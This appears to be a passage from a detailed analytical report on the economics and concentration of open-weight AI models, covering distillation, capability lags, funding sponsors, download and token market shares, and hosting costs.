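Released weights save more, because a developer can start from a finished model and skip the most expensive stage. They also spread methods. Lambert describes Chinese developers building openly on one another's work and thinks this could lead to faster breakthroughs than Silicon Valley's gossip. A leading developer can download the same weights but gains less, because its own model is usually better.

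Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, favours followers most clearly. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The table gives the results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per step | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
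| Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Same method, smaller model | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Same method, smallest model | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

This can be very cheap. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, of text. At the $2.19 per million tokens that DeepSeek first charged for R1's output, the text would cost about $8,800. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the text with the 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,300 at V3's rate. The total is close to the $10,000 in the first row of the entry table, but it excludes the cost of training R1 and Qwen2.5, which others had already paid.

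The same figures show that results fall quickly as the distilled model gets smaller, and that a model that scores well in mathematics can still be weak elsewhere, such as in recalling facts. Modern models also learn much of their reasoning by attempting problems and getting feedback, and followers have to pay for that training themselves. Epoch AI's best guess, based on patchy evidence, is that distillation lets a follower get close to the leaders' general abilities with several times less computing power, but not with ten times less.

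Cheaper computing helps everyone, but it helps most with matching an old result. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. The original run took 90 to 100 days. Better methods also reduce the computation needed. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 126 for the original GPT-4, with less than a sixth of the computation.

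A follower has lower costs, but it also competes for a smaller prize. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. If copying cuts the entry cost from $1 billion to $100 million, but last year's quality brings in $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the market still supports three developers. Copying makes room for more only if it reduces the entry cost by a larger proportion than it reduces the prize.

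### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares models on an index that combines several tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The latest closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

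Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so it depends on both how often developers release models and how good each one is. If one developer releases a model every six months and each is two months behind at release, the average lag is five months. If the interval doubles to a year, as Moonshot fears it might under the new American chip rule, the average lag rises to eight months. Releases from other developers would make the increase smaller.

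Averages over longer periods are more informative than the lag on one day. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It measured each day's lag from the last date when no closed model was clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. This method favors open-weight models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. Requiring a higher score raises the average to six months.

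Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a similar lag, about 4.4 months, by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. At the rate closed models are improving, that lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

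*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-weight models are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras, which began with larger training runs, then reasoning, then models that act as agents. The time open-weight models took to match the first closed model of an era halved with each new era. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding of a slightly longer lag, because closed developers keep improving after the first model of an era. Open-weight developers can match that model sooner and still be just as far behind the current best.

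All these figures probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models. Even so, a lag of several months is short for companies with so much less computing power. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

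### The dispute over distillation

American developers attribute this short lag partly to theft. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly used resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security.

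Anthropic objects partly because the campaigns broke its terms of service. It also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons, and that distillation gives Chinese companies some of the advantage that export controls on chips are meant to deny them.

The other side is concerned that governments will restrict an ordinary technique, though it does not defend fraudulent accounts. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies signed, describes distillation as a common way to improve and test models. The signatories ask lawmakers to deal with unlawful extraction through narrow legal and commercial rules. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of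 their own models. The two sides differ mainly on how serious the threat is and how broad the response should be.

China's commerce ministry answered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported in July. This is plausible, because anyone can download the weights of a Chinese model and generate as much text as they like. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows it.

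It is less clear how much the disputed exchanges helped. Anthropic attributes about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got as many as 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times the number needed to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges can't explain much of its models' quality, though DeepSeek may also have collected answers from other companies' models. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) supports the general claim. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

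The best test is what happens when distillation gets harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. One stops users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, because distillers can use such edits to draw out a model's reasoning. In November, Z.ai missed the planned release of its next large model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, and that the new chip rule could delay the model until 2027.

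If that person is right, distillation matters more than Lambert suggests. Lambert thinks it is becoming less relevant as models learn more from their own attempts at problems. But one anonymous account of one delayed model is not much evidence, and it will be hard to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the chip rule. A longer lag among developers with enough chips would be stronger evidence.

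### The most capable models and small models

For the most capable models, most of these effects favour concentration. Customers pay extra for the best model, so developers keep raising their spending, and revenue from a growing market funds larger runs instead of more companies. Experiments multiply the cost several times. Copying reduces concentration, but it only gets followers to within a few months of the leaders. The likely result is a handful of leaders and a somewhat larger group of followers, whose numbers depend on how cheaply they can copy. Leaders can slow the followers down by keeping their best models private.

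Developers can enter the market much more easily with small models. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored within about two points of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and would have cost about $700,000 to train at V3's rate. Google trained it partly on the output of a larger model, and that figure excludes the larger model's cost. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A developer may need only thousands of dollars to adapt an existing model for one purpose, so a small market can support many such developers.

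Low costs alone won't keep small-model development spread across many developers, though. A company that has already trained a large model can use it to make small versions cheaply, while an independent developer has to find a large model to train its small one from. Google and Alibaba can therefore afford to give away small models that an independent developer would have to sell. An independent developer can start from those free models, but it then depends on larger companies continuing to publish them.

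## Who pays for open-weight models

Bitcoin's software pays whoever finds a block, so no company has to decide to fund mining. Some volunteer networks pay tokens to people who help train an open-weight model, but no general system pays developers for publishing weights that others use. The money for their next model has to come from customers or from a sponsor with some other reason to pay.

### How rival hosts push down the price

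A developer can sell access to its own model, but once the weights are public, any host can sell the same thing. Suppose running the model costs 20 cents per million tokens. If the developer charges $1, a host can take its customers by charging 90 cents, and another can undercut that host, until the price is only a little above 20 cents. The hosts can still profit at that price because they paid nothing for the training, but the developer has to recover its training costs from the same thin margin.

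*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that the average price of open models in the summer of 2025 was 23 cents per million tokens, against $1.86 for closed ones. Z.ai, which develops open models, spent roughly $200 million on computing for research in a year. If both kinds of model cost 20 cents per million tokens to run, the developer of an open model would have to sell about 6,700 trillion tokens to earn back that amount, and the developer of a closed model would have to sell 120 trillion.

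Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five channels offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it. Nagle and Yue conclude that competition between hosts explains most of the price gap, but their statistics support this only weakly. Among open models, the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Some open models are also cheap because they are small. Better evidence for their conclusion is that different hosts charged similar prices for the same model, as competing sellers of identical goods usually do.

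A developer can still make money as a host if its costs are lower than its rivals'. In March 2025 DeepSeek reported that the chips serving its models cost about $87,000 a day to rent, and that the same traffic would have brought in $562,000 a day at R1's full price. Its actual revenue was much lower because much of the usage was free or discounted. But the figures suggest that a large, efficient host can earn a good margin at prices that leave smaller hosts with very little.

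### What the 20 and 4 per cent figures count

Open models account for 20 per cent of usage but only 4 per cent of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). It takes these figures from Mozilla's 2026 report. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that Mozilla draws on Nagle and Yue, whose exact figures are 20.67 and 4.18 per cent.

Those figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, and cover May to September 2025. OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of the market. The data leave out chatbot subscriptions, models that people run on their own machines and direct contracts with developers. Nagle and Yue think OpenRouter's customers are more willing than most to try open models.

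Nagle and Yue estimated revenue, meaning what customers paid, by multiplying the tokens each model processed by the lowest price any host charged. That money goes to the host. When an American host runs DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek may get nothing, so open-weight developers' share of revenue was probably below 4 per cent.

When Mozilla announced its report in July 2026, it said that open models had "roughly a third" of usage and 4 per cent of revenue, but these figures come from different periods. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, dates the 4 per cent to mid-2025, when open models had a fifth of usage. They had nearly a third of usage in late 2025, according to the same article.

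Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway works much like OpenRouter, has published more recent figures. The table uses Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) for June and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) for July.

| Period | Service | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending | What counts as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
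| May to September 2025 | OpenRouter | 20.7% | 4.2% | open models on any host |
| June 2026 | Vercel | 29% | just under 4% | four developers serving their own models |
| July 2026 | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% | four developers serving their own models |

Vercel counts only what DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai sold from their own servers, at list prices. This understates how much people use open models but is closer to what the developers earn.

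Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90 per cent of July's increase in spending share. Their new models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's, so some customers will pay high prices for an open-weight model that is good enough. However, Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, and *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Chinese developers typically publish the weights 10 to 14 days after launch. If Moonshot kept to that schedule, it had no rival hosts for K3 during most of the period Vercel measured. Its revenue from K3 after other hosts had the weights would better indicate how much customers will pay it for an open-weight model.

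### How much customers could pay

Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to cheaper open ones with better test scores. Very little of that would have gone to the developers of open models, since the saving comes from their low prices. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, suggests that customers stay with closed models because switching takes work, they trust established companies, and those companies can offer contractual assurances.

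The study also estimates that if open models had not existed, their users would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more for the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. That is roughly the most that open-weight developers could have earned by raising prices, because customers would have done better to switch if prices had risen further. It would have covered between one and five research computing budgets the size of Z.ai's, not counting salaries and data. The market has grown since, and the estimate leaves out people who run models themselves. Even so, customers' payments alone probably did not cover the cost of developing the open-weight models of 2025.

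### Selling chips

Nvidia benefits when people run AI models on its chips, whoever made the models. Cheaper models leave customers with more to spend on hardware. Gee (2026), in *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, compares this with Intel's move into motherboards in 1995. Intel wanted computers to be cheaper so that it would sell more processors. But it made about 85 per cent of processors, so cutting their price would have cost it money on almost every processor sold. It had only about 15 per cent of the motherboard market, so low prices there cost it much less, and other makers had to match them.

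Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, but that figure may be too high. AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* describes the $26 billion in Nvidia's filings as commitments to rent cloud computing until 2031, partly for a cloud service that Nvidia sells.

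Nvidia could easily afford even the full amount, about $5 billion a year, which is less than 3 per cent of its annual data-centre sales. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of sales, the models pay for themselves once they raise those sales by about 4 per cent. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the models have that effect, because demand for its chips has been growing quickly anyway.

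### Selling cloud services

Alibaba rents out computers as well as making the Qwen models, and RedMonk describes the models partly as a way to bring customers to its cloud. But customers who download Qwen can run it on a competitor's machines. Alibaba has responded by holding some models back. Alderson observes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that it increasingly releases them first, or only, through its own paid service. It released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. This gives large customers a reason to come to Alibaba while still offering small ones a free model.

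Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, was sceptical of releasing open-weight models in late 2025. RedMonk quotes him as saying, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon has since published the weights of its own model, Ergo. The most likely reason is that customers may rent Amazon's machines to run it, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

### Gaining users and talent

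Releasing weights for free can advertise a little-known company. DeepSeek began as an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund. Its R1 became the most liked model ever on Hugging Face, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026), and Gee reports that the company raised its first outside money in mid-2026. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave another reason for openness in a 2024 interview with the Chinese publication 暗涌 (Waves). He said it helps to attract engineers, who take pride in seeing others build on their work.

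Moonshot kept its models mostly closed until 2025. After it began publishing weights, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot's share of spending on Vercel's gateway quadrupled to 2.3 per cent in July 2026.

Fame may be the least durable motive. A company needs it most when it is unknown. Once the company has customers, free copies of its best model compete with its own sales. Investors may also lose patience before revenue covers the cost of training.

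### Selling services and custom work

Running a model reliably is harder than downloading it. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 51 per cent of organisations that adopted open models got them into regular use, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Shrivastava also reports that 67 per cent of AI projects reached regular use with an established supplier's help, compared with 33 per cent without it. Companies that hire help may have bigger budgets or easier projects, but the difference is large enough to suggest a market for that help.

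The French developer Mistral sells custom AI development. In 2025 it agreed to a five-year partnership worth €100 million with the shipping company CMA CGM, which wanted AI tools built for its business. IBM similarly gives away its small Granite models and sells related consulting and software.

Services can support small models more easily than large ones. The CMA CGM deal is worth €20 million a year, so Mistral would need about ten like it to match Z.ai's spending on research computing. Each deal also needs engineers. Mistral also restricts commercial use of some of its models, so that businesses have to pay for a licence.

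### Public and charitable money

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, has no sales to protect and publishes its Olmo models with their training data and code. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it a combined $152 million, slightly more than half of it from Nvidia. The total is less than Z.ai spent on research computing in one year, so it can pay for useful scientific models but not for competing with the leading companies for long.

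Governments have more money. China's National AI Industry Investment Fund has about $8 billion and helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to RedMonk, which doesn't say how much each receives. India's national programme offers developers some 38,000 chips at about 65 rupees an hour, around 40 per cent below the market price.

Subsidised chips make it cheaper to train a model, but they provide no income from publishing it. A government that wants open models has to make publication a condition of its support or persuade developers that publishing is in their interest.

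### When sponsors change their minds

In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing the Llama models did not hurt the company's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. Llama was then the best-known family of open-weight models. Meta later announced a very large version called Behemoth but never released its weights. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, a closed model.

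In August Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark, and promised to release its weights soon. It then announced a newer version with the same promise. Neither set of weights had appeared when RedMonk wrote. Meta's advertising business could have paid for open models throughout, so a sponsor that can pay for them won't necessarily do so.

Other developers have kept publishing weights but added conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Its licence for K3 is more restrictive than the one for the original K2. DeepSeek, by contrast, loosened its terms.

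A developer can use a licence to seek a share of what hosts earn, but the licence may be hard to enforce. RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights. If copyright does not apply, the developer would have to rely on contracts, which may not bind someone who got a copy from a third party.

Delaying the release of the weights is simpler. If a model stays competitive for six months, a developer that waits two weeks has exclusive use of it for about 8 per cent of that time, while one that waits 100 days has it for more than half. RedMonk finds that American developers often take 100 days or more, if they publish at all, and suspects that the reasons are now mostly commercial. Some long delays have other causes, though. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 96 days because Meta announced it while still training it.

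### New entrants

New sponsors have arrived as others have pulled back. Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 but made more than 100 releases in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent published eight or nine times as much as before. In 2026 the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model, and by June Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and Tencent's Hy3 Preview were among the five most used models on OpenRouter. The investor Tunguz also notes that Arcee, a small American developer, has done well. OpenAI, which had kept its main language models closed since 2020, published the gpt-oss models in 2025.

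This turnover is healthier than having everyone depend on Meta, but the number of publishers has grown faster than the number of ways to make money from publishing models. Xiaomi and Tencent, like Meta, pay for their models with profits from other businesses and could make the same decision Meta did. The start-ups depend on investors who will eventually want a return.

### What is left when a sponsor stops

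Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't recall them, even if a government orders it to. The value of this became clear in June 2026, when a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend its closed model Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Its customers' only option was to switch to other models.

Old weights still lose value because, without a successor, they fall steadily further behind the best closed models, even if others fine-tune them and make them cheaper to run. Alderson argues that open models hold down the prices of closed ones because customers could switch if prices rose sharply. If developers stopped publishing today, the threat of switching would fade first for the hardest tasks and remain strong for simple ones.

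Bitcoin mining recovers from departures more easily than open-weight development does. When miners quit, mining difficulty falls and the remaining miners earn more, as they did after China's crackdown in 2021. If a sponsor stops publishing open-weight models, the remaining developers may gain its users, but many of those users pay them nothing.

### The concentration that downloads miss

Funding for open-weight models is more concentrated than downloads suggest. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads on its platform rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, while companies' share fell from around 70 to 37 per cent. But many independent developers adapt models that a company paid to train. Even Cogito v2.1, which Hugging Face described as the leading American open-weight model in November 2025, was a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.

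Developers can also share a funder. Suppose ten developers each have a tenth of downloads, which gives an HHI of 1,000. If one funder supports five of them, another supports three, and the other two fund themselves, the HHI by funder is 3,600. Measures of mining concentration have the same problem, because some pools appear to share AntPool's templates.

Nvidia is the clearest real example of one company funding several open-weight developers. Besides making its own Nemotron models, it contributed to Ai2's award, took part in Mistral's 2025 funding round and led a $2 billion round for Reflection AI, an American start-up that plans to publish large open-weight models. A shareholder or donor can't usually decide what a developer publishes, and all these developers have other backers, so treating them as a single developer would exaggerate Nvidia's power. But if Nvidia's profits fell sharply,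 several could find it harder to raise money at the same time.

Open-weight models remained competitive after Meta changed its policy. Their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11 per cent in April 2026 to 36 per cent in July, and the best of them were still only about three months behind the closed leaders in December. But Chinese developers had already overtaken Llama, so this is only limited evidence of how much one sponsor matters.

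Losing the Chinese developers would be far more serious, and they could all stop publishing at once. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have different owners and compete, but all four answer to the same government. Beijing currently encourages them to publish because it wants the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. If it decided the best weights were too valuable or too dangerous to share, it could order all four to stop releasing new ones.

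## How concentrated open-weight AI is today

How concentrated open-weight AI looks depends on what is counted. Alibaba's Qwen models are by far the most downloaded open-weight language models, and in February 2026 they were the base for 69 per cent of new adapted versions. But DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models processed the most text of any open models on OpenRouter in January. In a study of every kind of open model, including image generators, the largest uploader had only 16 per cent of downloads.

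### Downloads of every kind of model

Longpre and colleagues studied Hugging Face's internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Some programs download a model again every time they start, so the study counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. It also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4 per cent of the downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

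Automatic downloads of old models also distort the counts. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small Meta model during testing, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. The main results therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Longpre and colleagues also tried a six-month limit in a revised version of the paper, and concentration still fell after 2022 and rose again in 2025.

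Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads. The paper gives HHIs of about 3,000 and 6,000 for 2021, one for developers and the other for countries. The HHI of 3,000 is presumably for developers, because an HHI of 6,000 would require a single developer to have at least 60 per cent of downloads.

Concentration fell after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, in August 2022. Thousands of people trained small add-ons for it, many of them for particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 per cent to more than half. That calculation credits adapted models to the developer of the base model, so the rise isn't just an effect of counting each add-on separately. But when an uploader doesn't name the base model, the calculation credits the uploader instead, so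 it probably still overstates how dispersed development became.

Concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14 per cent of downloads of models released in the year to August, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that a new consolidation may be starting. If so, it had not gone far. The ten largest uploaders that year had shares between 2.2 and 16.4 per cent, and the squares of those shares sum to 463. The other uploaders each had at most 2.2 per cent, so they add at most about 100. The HHI was therefore between about 460 and 570, equivalent to roughly 20 uploaders of equal size. Bitcoin's pools had an HHI of about 1,630 in May 2026.

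The largest uploader, lmstudio-community, specialises in converting other developers' models into formats that run well on home computers. It and two similar groups together accounted for more than 22 per cent of downloads.

### Language models alone

Models that write text accounted for only about 22 per cent of downloads among the most popular models in that study. Many of the others make images or turn text into numbers that a search engine can compare. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) left those out and tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT.

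This market is much more concentrated. By March 2026 Qwen had 942 million cumulative downloads, about 46 per cent of the total, and Meta's Llama had 476 million, about 23 per cent. Those two shares alone give an HHI of almost 2,700. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Llama had 11 per cent that month, so the HHI for new derivatives was at least 4,880.

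February was an unusually good month for Qwen because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share of new derivatives since May 2025 at 40 per cent or more. The growth in downloads may also look faster than it was, because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes only from the data up to July 2025, and Qwen gained about two thirds of its 942 million downloads after the start of September 2025.

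Small models account for much of Qwen's lead. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the tracked models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. Small models run on cheap hardware, and programmers often use them in automated tests, which inflates their download counts. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek led with 47 per cent of downloads.

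Alibaba's own figures are higher than Hugging Face's. In August 2026 the company announced more than 3 billion downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*) and 151,448 derivatives (Constellation Research). Alibaba may also be counting downloads from other sites. Alibaba leads by either count, since Hugging Face counted only 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta.

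### Why tokens give a different leader

Download counts favour small models, while token counts favour large models that hosts serve to many people. A host can download DeepSeek-V3 once and use that copy to answer millions of customers, whereas an automated test may download a small Qwen model every day to write one sentence.

Lambert and Brand's token figures come from OpenRouter and cover only the ten most used open models each month. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent of those tokens and Xiaomi 27.2 per cent. A developer such as Alibaba, whose users are spread over dozens of models, can have substantial total use but few models in the top ten.

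| What the study counts | Period | Leader | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of all kinds of recent model, by uploader (Longpre and colleagues) | year to August 2025 | lmstudio-community | 16.4% |
| Downloads of language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | Qwen | 46% |
| New derivatives of language models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | Qwen | 69% |
| Tokens from the ten most used open models on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31.1% |

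Longpre and colleagues did not use OpenRouter because it has a limited range of models and users. Lambert and Brand argue that all the available measures correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. This holds for countries, since Chinese developers had 56 per cent of cumulative downloads and 73 per cent of the January tokens, but not for companies, where the leader depends on the measure.

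By mid-2026, the six most used models on OpenRouter all came from China and were made by five companies, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. On this measure, open-weight AI is fairly dispersed among companies but highly concentrated in one country.

### A thousand versions of one model

Measured concentration also depends on who gets credit for adapted models. Suppose company A publishes a base model that gets 500,000 downloads. A thousand volunteers each publish an adapted version of it, and each version gets 1,000 downloads. Company B's unrelated model gets 500,000, bringing the total to 2 million.

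| Who gets credit for the adapted versions | Largest shares | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteers who made them | A 25%, B 25%, each volunteer 0.05% | 1,253 | 3 |
| Company A | A 75%, B 25% | 6,250 | 1 |

Suppose one group had published all thousand versions. If the group gets the credit, it has a 50 per cent share, A and B have 25 per cent each, and the HHI is 3,750.

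Whether to credit an adapted model to the base model's developer or to the adapter depends on what we are worried about. If the concern is who could hold back future progress, we should credit the developer, because nobody else can make A's next base model, whereas others could replace the volunteers by making new versions from A's weights. To see who decides which files people actually run, we should credit the adapter, who may have changed the model's behaviour or introduced a fault.

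Hugging Face hosted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer. Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

### What the 99.2 per cent figure means

The AI Wire also reports that, in Hugging Face's August 2026 analysis, 1.5 per cent of its model repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. (A repository is the set of files for one model.) theCUBE Research gives the same numbers.

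The 1.5 per cent figure is weaker evidence of concentration than it seems. Hugging Face had 2.96 million models, so 1.5 per cent is about 44,000. If those 44,000 had equal downloads and different owners, the HHI would be less than 1. The figure mainly reflects how easy it is to upload a model, even one that few people want. About 86 per cent of the models have had fewer than 200 downloads, and many of these are probably tests or unfinished work.

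Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that the 200 most downloaded models drew 49.6 per cent of downloads. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reports that the 50 most downloaded uploaders accounted for 80 per cent of downloads in late 2025.

Even these download totals show very little about which developers matter at the frontier, because they depend heavily on old models. One small model for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, about three quarters as many as Hugging Face counted for all Qwen models. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and models with more than 100 billion parameters accounted for only 1 per cent of all-time downloads.

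### Which open models scientists use

Scientific papers avoid some of these problems, because authors usually say which models they used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) used software to search 21 million articles and separate the models researchers used from those they only mentioned. It found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose research used language models.

Papers that use a single family of models are the most informative, since a paper that compares many models will include the popular ones anyway. In 2026, 44 per cent of these papers used open-weight models. Of those, half used Qwen, about a fifth used Llama and 7 per cent used DeepSeek. Among the open-weight papers, the HHI is about 3,000, close to the lower bound for language model downloads.

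Much of Qwen's lead comes from researchers in China. Among 2026 papers that used only one model family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, after adjusting for differences such as research field. Of those with no visible link to China, 9.2 per cent used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5 per cent used another open-weight model. Western researchers' use of models is therefore less concentrated on Qwen than use worldwide.

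Meta leads instead when the count covers a longer period. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Meta's open-weight models appeared in 15,126 of them and Alibaba's in 8,788. Meta's Llama had a head start, and published papers lag behind researchers' current choices.

### Why busy hosts have lower costs

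Most people can't run the largest models themselves, so concentration among hosts matters too. A host saves money by batching, or processing many customers' requests together. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and this usually takes much longer than the arithmetic for one request. The chip can use each weight it reads for every request in the batch.

Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour and takes a hundredth of a second to read the weights it needs for each step. With one request at a time, it produces 360,000 tokens an hour, at $5.56 per million. With 50 requests at a time, it produces up to 18 million, at 11 cents per million. The real saving is somewhat smaller because each step slows down as the batch grows, and the saving stops increasing when the chip reaches its arithmetic or memory limit.

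The largest models need especially big batches. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer that is divided into sections called experts has 256 of them, and each token uses eight. In a batch of 32 tokens, an expert handles only one token on average, so the chip reads a lot of data for very little computation. DeepSeek said in early 2025 that it solved this by spreading the model over 144 chips and sending them very large batches.

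At the speeds DeepSeek reported, a group of 144 chips would produce about 23 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek's own service was producing 168 billion, about the output of seven such groups. A host with a seventh of that traffic could therefore run batches as large as DeepSeek's. A bigger host would need more groups of chips, but its cost per token would be about the same.

Batching therefore makes it hard for very small hosts to compete on price, but a popular model can still support several efficient hosts. An unpopular model may support only one, because a host can't batch requests for different models together. Running a model on fewer, newer chips with more memory would reduce the traffic a host needs to be efficient.

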